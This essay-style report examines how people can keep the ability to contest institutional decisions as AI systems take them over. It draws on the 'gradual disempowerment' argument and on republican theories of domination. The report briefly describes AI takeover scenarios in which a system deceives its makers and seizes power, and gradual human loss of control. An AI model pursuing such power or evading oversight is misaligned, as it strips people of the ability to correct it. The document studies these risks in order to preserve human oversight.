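# Preserving contestability as AI systems take over institutional decisions

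## Institutions, automated decisions and the gradual loss of human influence

Contestability is the capacity of people affected by a decision to challenge it and, when their case is good, to get it changed. A claimant relies on it when appealing against the refusal of a disability benefit, as does a union that takes a dismissal to a tribunal or a village that goes to court over a planning rule. Lawyers and political philosophers have long written about contestability. It now also concerns artificial intelligence (AI), because governments, firms and other institutions are handing parts of their decisions to AI systems. Some researchers think this could continue, one reasonable replacement at a time, until people have little influence over the institutions they live under.

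An institutional decision is a choice that an organization makes under its own rules and that affects other people. Examples include a welfare office refusing a benefit, a delivery platform suspending a courier, and a city council setting a budget. The claimant and the courier are "decision subjects", the people about whom somebody decides. A budget has thousands of decision subjects, and most will never find out which line affected them, which makes it harder to challenge than a refusal letter. Making a rule is also an institutional decision, because a rule settles many later cases in advance. US agencies have started to use AI in writing rules, as Newhouse reported in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026).

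### From advice to decision

The term "AI-mediated decision" covers a range of AI involvement in institutional decisions. At the low end, the AI system only advises. For example, a caseworker reads both a file and the system's summary of it, then decides. Further along the range, the system chooses which options an official sees, for instance by ranking job applicants and dropping most of them. Further still, it makes a decision that takes effect only once a person approves it. At the high end, it decides alone, and an official learns of the case only if somebody complains.

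Much can go wrong well before institutions fully automate a decision, although full automation attracts most of the worry. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) describes a recruiter with an AI-generated shortlist, a credit officer with a risk score and a procurement director with a ranked list of suppliers. Each has full formal authority to choose. Yet the recruiter never sees the files of applicants whom the system left off the shortlist, and so cannot correct mistakes in them.

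The US Department of Veterans Affairs runs a system that uses information already in a veteran's records to fill in answers on the toxic exposure memoranda its claims processors complete. *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (Oliverio, 2026) gives the department's own figures of more than 181,000 forms, 98.12% accuracy and about 54,600 working hours saved, or about 18 minutes a form. If the accuracy rate applies to whole forms rather than single answers, roughly 3,400 forms had an error in them. Some of the time saved was presumably time a person used to spend reading the record, which is how they would catch an error.

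According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), US federal agencies reported more than 3,600 AI uses for 2025 and classed 445 of them as "high-impact", meaning that the AI output is the principal basis for an outcome. These counts are rough because agencies report on themselves, and the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report at all. The growth rate is also uncertain. Brookings puts the rise over 2024 at 69%, while Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts it at 105%.

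When an agency labels an AI use "high-impact", it must give information about testing, impact assessment, monitoring and appeals. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lack some of that information. The Biden administration had asked agencies to flag systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes, but the Trump administration narrowed this to systems that serve as the principal basis for a decision. Most of the flagged uses that Brookings could trace from one year to the next kept their status, but agencies downgraded 32, saying in more than half of those cases that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. The government's personnel office advised in August 2026 that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the stricter category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).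 If that includes tools that rank applicants, an agency could let a system determine whose applications a person reads without having to document any way to appeal.

Surveys differ on how much autonomy firms give AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* reported in December 2026 on a survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders, 41% of whom said their organizations let AI agents make or approve material business decisions. Only 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery in place across most or all of their agents. British financial firms seem far more cautious. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) that 80% of firms responding to a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy.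 About 100 firms responded, all of them regulated, so the survey is a poor guide to less supervised industries. The EY question doesn't separate approving decisions from making them. Neither survey gives a separate figure for decisions about individual people, which would be the most useful one.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

People can delegate decisions on this scale without losing influence. They have always handed decisions to officials, accountants and judges, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that they routinely do so while keeping ways to change the objectives, rules and authority they have delegated. The worry is that they might not keep them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) makes the fullest case for that worry. Its title refers to the permanent loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states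 as AI replaces people in many small steps.

The argument consists of six claims. The first is that large social systems such as markets and governments are currently fairly well "aligned" with people, in the modest sense that they tend to produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to do so. The second is that these systems stay aligned because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because the systems need human work and thought to function. The third is that if AI takes over the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.

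The fourth claim is that these systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and that AI would pursue such rewards more effectively than people do. Recommendation algorithms that make content more addictive are an early example. The fifth is that the systems depend on each other, so problems in one spread to others. For example, a company that profits from replacing its workers can spend the profits on lobbying for rules that make further replacement easier. The last claim is that if this goes far enough in several systems at once, humans end up disempowered, unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way, and perhaps eventually unable to secure food and shelter.

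Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to check another, for example by having the state tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, shifts the burden onto the second system. Citizens who live on state payments lose their economic leverage over the state, which gains leverage over them. This seems right, but it shows only that redistribution makes people more dependent on their political institutions, not that those institutions will fail.

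Kulveit and colleagues expect most of the replacements to happen because keeping humans costs too much. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that does not, and a state that relies on human staff falls behind its rivals. Tight budgets can have the same effect inside a single agency. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop had become "untenable" because the resources were gone, as Will reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (2026). Rojas was talking about IT work, not farmers' benefits, and wanted AI agents to have minimal privileges. A customs official at the same event spoke in favor of keeping humans in the loop. The case still fits the pattern Kulveit and colleagues describe, because the department could no longer pay for human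 judgment even though nobody had concluded that it was worthless.

People could also start to lose influence before AI replaces anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in people's everyday use of AI, suggests that workers will first have to compete with teams of a person and an AI assistant. If such teams win on efficiency while their output drifts from what people working alone would have valued, people lose influence even though a human still holds every job.

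The first two claims describe the world as it is, but the whole argument depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as their shared assumption. If AI stalled well short of human ability in most kinds of work, institutions would still need people and much of the argument would no longer hold. This objection is stronger against the catastrophic ending than against the early stages, because employers can already buy AI capable of producing a shortlist that shuts out an applicant.

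### Explicit and implicit influence

The argument depends largely on the difference between explicit and implicit influence. People exert explicit influence deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting, or buying from one firm and not another. They have implicit influence, whether or not they intend it, because institutions cannot run without them. Wages make up about 60% of US national output and consumer spending about 70%, according to figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite, so an economy that ignored what people can do and what they want to buy would not function well. States need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and they need most people to obey most laws without being forced. Even a dictator depends on police officers, who can refuse to work or to follow an order.

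People's deliberate efforts to influence an institution can depend on whether the institution needs them. A strike works only because the employer needs the workers' labor. A government might read a petition more attentively if the people who signed it also pay taxes. An institution that stopped needing the people who use its formal channels could therefore become harder to influence, even if it kept every channel open and changed no laws.

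Kulveit and colleagues concede that the importance of implicit influence is hard to see because nobody has ever observed its absence. Their nearest real case is the "rentier state", a country that lives off oil or similar income rather than taxes on its citizens. Such states tend to be less responsive, since people who pay little tax engage less in politics and the rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. The pattern has exceptions, most obviously Norway, which was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Norway is not a clean test, because it still taxes its citizens heavily and needs their labor. But it suggests that ways of challenging a government, if they are in place first, can survive some reduction in the government's dependence on its citizens. Hopeful and gloomy readers of the argument would probably disagree mainly about how large a reduction they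 could survive.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe two end points. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer and safer than today but have less and less influence over society. Labor's share of income tends toward zero, and people live on dividends or state payments in an economy that increasingly serves the purposes of AI systems. Crime falls and public services improve. Elections continue, but elected politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. Human art might flourish more than ever, even as it matters less to the wider culture than it ever has. The paper compares this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whose artists do remarkable work from the margins of modern states.

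*Absolute* disempowerment means that people struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms. AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Law becomes too complicated for anyone to follow without a machine, and officials come to treat human input as a source of error or a security risk.

Absolute disempowerment is plainly terrible, but relative disempowerment is harder to judge because people living under it might have few complaints. Republican political philosophy holds that power over people is objectionable when they do not control it, even if whoever holds it is kind. A practical objection is that people who have lost control cannot regain it if the kindness stops. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* includes this concern in its definition, which counts disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it.

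Gradual disempowerment requires neither a sudden jump in AI ability nor an AI that seeks power. Most AI safety research has focused on a different kind of scenario, in which an AI system with its own goals suddenly seizes power, perhaps after a period of deceiving its makers. But people could gradually lose influence over institutions even if every AI system in them followed its instructions correctly. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions will not be enough.

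A seizure of power by a small group of humans differs from the gradual scenario because identifiable people gain the influence that others lose. In the gradual scenario, ministers and chief executives lose influence along with everyone else, because they too end up signing what AI systems have prepared. The distinction may be less clear in practice. An automated police force would be very useful to a would-be autocrat, and a citizen who cannot get a permit refusal overturned may be unable to tell whether a small group is responsible or no one in particular is.

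### What contestability is, and what it is not

Influence, in this argument, is broad enough to include buying coffee and paying taxes. Contestability is narrower and easier to look for in a particular institution. Under the definition at the start, a challenge must be able to change the decision, and must do so because the case is good. A complaints office that can apologize but not change the decision fails the first condition, and an agency that gives way only to people with expensive lawyers fails the second. Contestability is also not a veto, since a claimant with a bad case should lose.

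Institutions often offer transparency, oversight or participation, which resemble contestability but are different from it. Transparency lets people find out what the institution did and why. A veteran can learn from the federal AI inventory that software fills in exposure forms, but this does nothing to correct the veteran's own form. Oversight means that someone, such as an auditor, inspector or supervisor, monitors the system. But overseers choose what to examine, and an auditor who reports that 98% of decisions were correct may well leave the other 2% uncorrected. Participation gives people a say, usually beforehand, through a consultation or vote, but an agency can read every comment and still do what it had planned.

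Transparency, oversight and public participation all help people contest decisions, but they are not enough if no official has the authority to reverse a decision. It is hard to dispute a decision without knowing the reasons for it, and an audit may reveal the pattern that wins an appeal. However, an agency could consult the public for a year about a system, have an independent auditor, and give a claimant full reasons for refusing her a benefit, and she would still be unable to get the benefit if no official could reverse the refusal.

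A society could gradually lose much of its ability to challenge institutions without noticing. Services might improve as that ability declined, and people who are getting what they want seldom test whether they could object. Which features of institutions keep people able to challenge them as AI systems make more of the decisions, and how would anyone know that this ability was fading?

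## What domination is, and who dominates when an AI system decides

Republican political philosophers (unrelated to the US party) argue that people should be able to challenge even decisions that treat them well, because a person is free only if nobody has uncontrolled power over her choices. They call being subject to such power "domination" and its absence "non-domination". Philip Pettit has done the most to develop the idea since the 1990s, alongside the historian Quentin Skinner, drawing on Roman writers and on English and American writers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries.

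### The kindly master

The standard example of domination is a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. Republican writers thought this slave was plainly unfree, because he does what he wants only with the master's permission. They therefore rejected the idea that freedom is simply the absence of interference, which would make him free for as long as the kindness lasted. The seventeenth-century author Algernon Sidney, whom Pettit (2002) quotes in *Keeping Republican Freedom Simple*, counted as a slave even someone who serves "the best and gentlest man in the world".

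Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, compares this view with two others. For Thomas Hobbes, an obstacle makes a choice unfree only if it blocks the option the person wants. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then become free by learning to like prison. He thought a choice is free only if every option is open, including those the person doesn't want. Pettit adds that no one else must have the power to close any of them.

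*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) defines interference as removing one of a person's options, penalizing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An employer who can fire workers for their political opinions dominates them in what they say, even if she lets them say whatever they like at election time. *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit 2019) defines A as free in making a choice insofar as no other party, B, has an uncontrolled power to interfere with it deliberately. This makes freedom a matter of degree, because interfering can be more or less burdensome for B and can affect more or fewer of A's choices.

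The word "uncontrolled" matters because interference that a person controls does not dominate her. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, recounts Pettit's example of someone who wants to drink less. She gives a friend the key to her alcohol cabinet and makes him promise to return it only at 24 hours' notice. When he refuses to hand it over tonight, he interferes with her choice, but on terms she set. If he kept the key for his own reasons, even out of concern for her health, he would dominate her.

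By the same reasoning, republicans can accept laws and taxes. Pettit holds that a fair law restricts people's choices without dominating them, and that this restriction is less bad than having a master who leaves you alone. Skinner considers the two equally bad.

Republicans do not object to every trivial power. Pettit thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it affects the "basic liberties", the choices people need to be able to make to live well in their society. He suggests an "eyeball test": people have enough protection if they can look each other in the eye without good reason for the fear or deference that a power to interfere might inspire.

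If the law entitles someone to a benefit, refusing it removes options she would otherwise have had. The refusal can therefore count as interference, even though the agency may seem only to withhold a gift. Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, adds that people depend on public administration and health care to exercise their basic liberties at all. Someone who cannot get treatment, for instance, may be unable to work.

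### Three tests of arbitrary power

Republicans traditionally called uncontrolled power "arbitrary", but they disagree about what makes it so. Pettit's 1997 book *Republicanism* used what could be called an interest test. As Pettit restated it five years later, power is arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to track the "avowed or readily avowable interests" of the people subject to it. These are interests that people acknowledge as their own or readily would, so an official's private theory of what is good for claimants does not count. Power is also arbitrary if the official serves their interests only voluntarily, as the kindly master does.

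Frank Lovett's 2010 book *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* instead uses a rule test, under which power is arbitrary to the extent that it is not constrained by effective rules, procedures or goals that everyone concerned knows about. The rules do not have to be good ones to make power less arbitrary. Lovett's article *What counts as arbitrary power?* discusses the question at length.

By the time of *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit had replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled". Under the resulting control test, as Simpson summarizes it, B's power over A is controlled if B can use it only on terms that A imposes and in a direction that A has the influence to determine. A citizen with sole control of the state would dominate the others, so for state power the test requires that each citizen have an equal share of control.

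Suppose a welfare agency uses an AI system to decide claims for disability benefit. The system is right 99% of the time and decides doubtful cases in the claimant's favour, but nobody can appeal. If 100,000 people apply, 1,000 get a wrong decision, and those wrongly refused can do nothing about it. Whether the agency's power is arbitrary depends on what keeps the system as it is. The table compares two versions of this system with a harsh one.

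| What keeps the system as it is | Interest test | Rule test | Control test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's goodwill. It can change the criteria whenever it likes. | Arbitrary | Arbitrary | Arbitrary |
| A law with generous criteria, which auditors enforce. Claimants had no say in it. | Not arbitrary | Not arbitrary | Arbitrary |
| A law with harsh criteria, which auditors enforce. Claimants had no say in it. | Arbitrary | Not arbitrary | Arbitrary |

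An agency that is generous by choice is like the kindly master, and it fails every test however accurate its system is. The tests give different results once a law binds the agency. If the law is generous, the agency fails only the control test, because claimants have no influence over a scheme that other people designed for their good. If the law is harsh, the agency passes only the rule test. Even a law that excluded everyone with a mental illness would satisfy that test, provided the agency applied the law strictly. Lovett could reply that such a law is unjust for some reason other than domination. Still, this seems a serious weakness in a theory meant to explain what is wrong with unaccountable power.

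The generous law looks better in the table than it would to one of the 1,000 people who received a wrong decision. Auditors who check the overall error rate force the agency to serve claimants' interests in general, but nothing forces it to serve that person's. A rule is also not very effective for that person if the system misapplied it and nobody will correct the mistake. So even the interest and rule tests give some support to individual appeals.

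Machine learning poses a specific problem for the rule test. A model trained on past cases may not follow the published criteria, and its internal numbers are not rules that claimants or officials know. Publishing the law therefore does not show that the law constrains the system.

Most real claimants can vote, which gives them a small share of control over the criteria. Pettit thinks people need to be able to contest what the state does as well as choose who runs it. Under his "tough-luck test", people who lose out, such as those who will have a state prison built near their homes, should have good reason to think they were merely unlucky and that the decision did not depend on an "ill or indifferent will". The benefits agency may bear claimants no ill will, but if it knows it gets about 1,000 cases wrong and offers none of those people a remedy, they could reasonably call it indifferent.

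### Who holds the power

On Pettit's account, domination requires a dominator, and it is not obvious who that is when software decides. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argued in *Rule by Automation* (2022) that it is not the software. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, reports their three reasons for thinking that automated government could reduce domination: algorithms have no will or intentions and so cannot dominate anyone, they remove officials' discretion in applying the law, and they remove biases that come from an official's mood, hunger or pride. This would help a claimant who has spent years being careful not to annoy a hostile caseworker.

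The claim that software has no will is stronger for a fixed scoring formula than for the AI agents that institutions now use. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably bring about a goal as circumstances vary, guided by its representations of them. Some agents make new plans as situations arise. Others, such as a team of lifeguards with a drill for each kind of emergency, only choose among plans they already have. Pettit says even the lifeguards would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

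Pettit developed these definitions for people and groups, but AI systems can resemble both of his cases. A benefits system that sorts claims into ready-made categories looks rather like the lifeguards, and an AI agent that works out its own ways to reduce fraud looks like a planner. Pettit also requires a dominator to know that it has the power to interfere. It is unclear whether an AI system can know this in the relevant sense, although some can describe their own permissions and plan around them.

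If AI systems can be agents, good intentions would not stop them from dominating people. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies Pettit's standard to an extreme case and concludes that a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor dominates citizens who have no effective way to contest its decisions. It adds that citizens would find it difficult to share control equally over an agent that far outperforms them.

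A second argument treats the AI system as a channel for other people's power. According to Hamilton, Sparks and Jayaram themselves accept that an algorithm may "simply transmit the will of its creators", so a bank that uses one to decide on loans must still answer to citizens. Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, calls a system's developers and deployers its "shapers". Maas argues that they dominate the people the system affects because they make the important decisions, AI's opacity makes it hard to hold anyone responsible, and wider social structures weaken people's ability to object.

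On this view, automation can move discretion without removing it. A hostile caseworker can make life difficult for a few hundred people, while whoever sets the threshold in an automated system can do so overnight for every claimant in the country.

The agency and the developer may both have this kind of power. The agency chose the system and can stop using it, while the developer can change how the model behaves. Suppose the developer sells a general-purpose model and does not know that an agency uses it to decide benefits. An update might unintentionally raise the refusal rate. Because Pettit requires a dominator to know of its power, this developer would not dominate claimants until it learned how the agency used its model. It seems odd that the claimants' freedom should depend so much on what the developer knows. The agency cannot claim ignorance, since it knows that it has handed its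 decisions to a model that somebody else can change.

A third view is that domination can be structural, coming from laws, norms and economic arrangements. Pettit accepts this in a secondary sense, in which poverty, sexist norms or one-sided bargaining rules dominate people by making it more or less certain that some agent will be able to dominate them. Other republicans think that structures can dominate in their own right.

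*Does a Mugger Dominate?* (Gädeke, 2019) considers a mugger, who can interfere with a victim but has no lasting position of power over her. Gädeke argues that defining domination as a capacity to interfere either makes it far too broad or turns it back into a theory about interference. Unlike a mugger, a benefits agency has lasting power over claimants, because they need the money, have no legal right of appeal, and cannot get the benefit anywhere else.

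The structural view is helpful when no one is obviously to blame, as in gradual disempowerment, where each institution replaces people for ordinary reasons of cost. Pettit points out that there can be someone to complain to about an injustice even when no one committed it. The state may be the right body to complain to simply because it can fix the problem.

Each view suggests different remedies. If the AI system itself dominates, people need to limit what it may decide and keep the ability to overrule it or shut it down. If it transmits the power of those who shape it, claimants need enforceable rights against the agency, and the agency needs some control over what the developer changes. Explanations would not be enough, because, as Maas argues, a dictator who explains exactly when, how and why he will interfere with his subjects is still a dictator. Maas also thinks that inviting the public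 to help design AI systems achieves little unless the law gives its participation "teeth". If the domination is structural, even a good appeals office will leave claimants in a weak position until the law or their economic circumstances change.

Treating the AI system as a channel seems most justified for the benefits systems that agencies could use today, because there is always an agency that adopted the system and could drop it. The approach is also practical, because a court can hear a claimant's case without first deciding whether software has a will. It would become less adequate if agencies could no longer run without the system, because their power to drop it would then be mostly formal.

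### Is the probability of interference all that matters?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer hold that you are free to do something as long as nobody prevents you from doing it, a view Hillel Steiner shares and Moen defends. They therefore deny that another person's power is enough to make you unfree. A master's power matters because of how likely he is to use it.

Carter and Kramer's view can explain some of what is wrong with slavery. A slave who must flatter his master to avoid a beating is not free to both stay silent and escape the beating, so he has lost a combination of options. But if the risk of interference is close to zero and the slave has no need to flatter anyone, they see hardly any loss of freedom.

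Lovett and Pettit reply that republicans care about probability too, but want protection that does not depend on how likely the powerful are to turn hostile. Suppose one agency has a 1% chance of wanting to refuse a valid claim, and nothing would stop it. Another has a 50% chance of wanting to, but courts would block 98% of its attempts. The probability of a wrongful refusal is 1% in both cases. If only probability mattered, claimants at the two agencies would be equally free, other things being equal. A republican would say that the claimant at the second agency is much freer, because her benefit depends less on what the agency happens to want.

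Pettit also argues that if freedom depended only on the probability of interference, people could become freer by ingratiating themselves with the powerful. Carter and Kramer reply persuasively that someone who has to flatter officials has already lost the option of being rude and still getting paid. AI makes this exchange more awkward for republicans because being deferential doesn't change the output of a fixed scoring system. When such a system replaces a caseworker, one of the most visible signs of domination may disappear. Republicans then have to rest their case on the power of the people behind the system, which claimants may never notice.

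In practice the two sides should often want the same safeguards. Nobody can say with much confidence how likely an agency is to tighten its criteria over the next twenty years, particularly if it is short of money. Someone who cares only about that probability still has reason to want a court that could stop the agency from doing so.

### Could any large group dominate?

Simpson argues that republican freedom is impossible. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him by acting together. If one master is ready to attack and the other two are kind, the slave depends on the goodwill of both kind masters, because either could join the attacker. Simpson thinks the slave is still dominated if all three are kind, because a change of heart would put him in danger and Pettit does not count goodwill as protection. Everyone lives among people who could overpower them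 by acting together, so Simpson concludes that nobody is free in the republican sense.

Republicans cannot easily answer Simpson's objection by denying that unorganized groups have power, because they rely on the people to resist a government that stops answering to them, and no individual can do that alone. Simpson argues that if the people have this power over the state, they also have it over any individual, and if they lack it, the state dominates everyone.

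Lovett and Pettit answer with the example of a woman who jogs through a park each evening. Any two neighbors who wanted to attack her could do so as a team only if each knew of the other's wish and they had an obvious way of acting on it. Without that, they could become a threat but do not yet have power over her. By contrast, the white customers in a café in the segregated American South already dominate a Black customer who enters, even if they leave him alone, because each of them knows that the others would help throw him out.

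Pettit later added that the people can check the state because constitutions and elections give them a plan for doing so, but they have no similar plan for persecuting a particular citizen. In the same way, the rules of the road let drivers jointly avoid collisions but don't give them a way to jointly attack cyclists.

The reply succeeds against the claim that *everyone* is always dominated, but Lovett and Pettit concede that Simpson's slave may have good reason to fear three kind masters who could easily team up, even if they do not yet dominate him. His reason is the *probability* that they will team up, which moves part of the theory closer to Carter and Kramer's. The reply also depends on coordination being difficult, and AI systems could make it easier by helping people find allies and make plans.

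Simpson concludes that freedom depends partly on civic virtue. This is a useful caution for designers of appeals systems, because the judges and officials who run them could collude or stop caring. Safeguards can make domination less extensive, but they still rely on people being willing to use them properly.

### Is the real complaint about inferiority?

Niko Kolodny thinks republicans have misidentified the problem. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that people have a claim against being set beneath another person in a social hierarchy. On Pettit's account of the book, this can happen when someone has power over you, has more power than you over others, or has higher status than you for no good reason. The inequality is less objectionable if it is brief, limited in scope or easy to escape, or if officials act for impersonal reasons and have to answer to the public.

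Kolodny thinks it is a category mistake to say that an individual ranks below a collective body, so a claimant can be inferior to the people who run a welfare agency but not to the agency itself. The same presumably goes for software. On this view, replacing a condescending caseworker with an impartial program might remove much of what was objectionable, even if claimants had no appeal. But officials would still control the program, and claimants could still complain of being at the mercy of people who are not accountable to them.

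Pettit objects that subordination, as Kolodny describes it, depends too much on attitudes. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If the only problem were subordination, Torvald could solve it by being entirely well-meaning and regretting his legal power, and Nora could help by becoming defiant. Pettit thinks Nora needs a change in the law, which seems right. The same applies to the benefits claimant, who would be no safer if the agency were humble or the claimant defiant. But a system that nobody controls arbitrarily might still treat some people as second-class, and Kolodny's view accounts for this while Pettit's might not.

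### What someone who rejects republicanism can keep

The most basic reason for wanting appeals is that some decisions are wrong, as they were for 1,000 of the 100,000 imaginary claimants. This reason doesn't depend on a theory of freedom. Carter and Kramer can add that safeguards reduce the risk of future interference, and Kolodny can add that officials should be accountable to people who are their equals.

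In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) offer the further reason that the way an institution treats people matters apart from the outcome. They cite a 2019 experiment in which an algorithm divided goods among members of a group. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make people think it was fairer, but letting them discuss and change the division did, even though 80% of the groups left it as it was. As Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge, participants may have discovered that the division was already the best available. The experiment also measured whether people *thought* the process was fair, which they could be wrong about. Still, it suggests that people can value the ability to change a decision even when they do not use it.

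These reasons do not justify everything a republican would want. If a benefits system made no mistakes, treated claimants as equals and had almost no chance of ever getting worse, a critic of republicanism could think claimants lost little by having no appeal. A republican would still object if the agency could change the system at will. This disagreement matters less when an agency has a known error rate and an uncertain budget, because both sides then have good reasons to want a way to overturn its decisions.

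## How the power to challenge restrains those who decide

An appeal corrects the decision being appealed. Pettit argues that the power to challenge also gives people some control over decisions they never dispute, and that a system with fair elections but no way to challenge the government is only partly democratic. If he is right, even claimants who would never think of appealing have an interest in being able to appeal.

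### Authors and editors

Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, contrasts two views of what democracy is for. On the familiar view, it lets a people impose its collective will, so voting is nearly all that matters. On Pettit's own view, it makes government act on "public reasons", the considerations that everyone in a society accepts as relevant when arguing about policy. For example, shorter journeys would be a public reason to build a new road, and making life harder for people in the countryside would be a public reason not to. Enriching the minister's friends would not be a public reason to build it. People who accept the same reasons may still weigh them differently, and then they need a fair procedure, such as a vote, to settle the matter.

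A government can fail by missing a policy that public reasons support, which Pettit calls a false negative, or by adopting one that they do not support, which he calls a false positive. Elections guard against false negatives because parties that want votes have a motive to look for good policies. They are much worse at preventing false positives, because a majority can vote for its own interests at a minority's expense, and insiders with money or connections can obtain favors that voters never hear about. Pettit therefore wants individuals and groups to be able to challenge a decision, with some prospect of winning, on the ground that public reasons do not support it.

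He compares the arrangement to publishing. Voters, acting together through their representatives, write policy as an author writes a text. Individuals and groups act as editors, who can get the text amended or rejected without having written it. He therefore calls what elections provide "authorial control" and the power to challenge "editorial control".

Comparing citizens to editors slightly overstates their power. A newspaper editor can refuse to print an article, whereas a claimant can only ask a tribunal to change a decision. Pettit accepts this, since he describes citizens as able to *trigger* an impartial ruling. Somebody else makes that ruling, and critics of his theory object mostly to who that is.

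Editors also need a text that makes sense, which is Pettit's main reason for rejecting government by referendum. Suppose three residents of a town vote on a night shelter.

| | The town can afford a shelter | If it can afford one, it should build one | It should build one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident A | Yes | No | No |
| Resident B | No | Yes | No |
| Resident C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

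The majority votes are inconsistent even though each resident is consistent. Someone who wants to contest the refusal has no reasoning to attack, because the town as a whole had none. Representatives can at least notice a contradiction and fix it, so Pettit thinks they leave more room for challenge by argument. A person disputing an AI system's output would face a similar difficulty if the output did not follow from any grounds the institution could state.

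### Three forms of editorial control

Pettit divides editorial control into three forms. Control is *interventional* when a challenge changes a decision. It is *inhibitory* when officials hold back because they expect a challenge, as a journalist leaves out a paragraph that the editor would cut. It is *virtual* when nobody challenges the decision and officials do not have to hold back, but people could have stepped in. For example, an editor who prints an article unchanged still shares responsibility for it because she could have stopped it.

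Claimants can have three kinds of control over a benefits agency that could stop paying anyone who misses an appointment. If the agency stops paying a claimant and she wins her money back on appeal, she has exercised interventional control. If the agency drops the plan because its lawyers warn that tribunals would reverse these decisions, claimants have inhibitory control. If the agency never wanted such a rule, claimants have virtual control as long as they could have defeated it.

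Pettit (2004) points out in *Depoliticizing Democracy* that only intervention has a direct causal effect. The other forms depend on whether the government would have acted differently if people's views had been different, which makes virtual control easy to claim and hard to verify. A claimant who has never heard of the appeals tribunal has no virtual control, because she could not have changed the decision however strongly she objected. This is true even if the law gives her a right of appeal and her silence looks like satisfaction.

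Pettit thinks people can challenge government by argument only if their society has shared public reasons, a government that is open about what it does and why, and enough trust that people expect a fair hearing. He expects the shared reasons to emerge as a by-product of public debate. That seems plausible for taxes and roads, which people often argue about, but less plausible for the settings of an AI system that few people know exists.

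### Reactive and proactive contestation

Contestation is reactive when people respond to what government does, or are ready to respond. Formal channels include courts, administrative tribunals, human rights commissions and ombudsmen (officials who investigate complaints against public bodies). Informal channels include newspapers, demonstrations and civil disobedience. Opposition parties in parliament also challenge the government on people's behalf, as do groups that campaign for causes such as the environment or consumer protection. Pettit thinks these groups probably matter more in this role than elected politicians do.

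Pettit cites the historian Oliver MacDonagh, who found that Victorian governments improved conditions in factories and on emigrant ships in response to publicized abuses and popular outrage, not because reformers had been elected. Public anger made governments adopt good policies as well as drop bad ones, so editing policy can become a way of authoring it. Pettit is happy with that, since real editors often become something like co-authors.

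Proactive contestation sets limits in advance, so that people have less to challenge later. Pettit assigns three kinds of institution to it:

- Constitutional constraints, such as individual rights or a requirement that two chambers pass each law, rule out conduct that people would certainly contest with good reason.
- Depoliticized bodies make decisions on which politicians have a conflict of interest. Electoral commissions draw constituency boundaries, central banks set interest rates, and independent auditors and statisticians report on what government has done.
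- Consultation lets people raise objections while a proposal can still change.

Pettit would extend depoliticization to criminal sentencing. Even if a lenient system works well overall, someone who avoided prison under it will eventually commit a horrific crime, and a politician can then win votes by demanding harsher sentences. In the 1988 US presidential campaign, George Bush attacked Michael Dukakis over a crime that a Massachusetts prisoner committed while on temporary release, although the state's crime figures compared well with those elsewhere. Pettit proposes that a commission set sentencing guidelines based on their overall costs and benefits, while parliament keeps ultimate control.

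In *The what, the why and the how of democracy*, Pettit (2025) distinguishes hands-on protest, in which citizens act for themselves, from arm's-length protest through bodies such as inspectorates, campaign groups and citizen assemblies. Either kind can be active or on standby.

Proactive limits protect even people who would never complain. A law that requires an official to read the whole file before refusing a claim, for example, helps a claimant who is too ill to appeal. But agencies sometimes break such laws, and then someone has to notice and object, so proactive limits still depend on reactive contestation.

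### When does the threat of a challenge deter?

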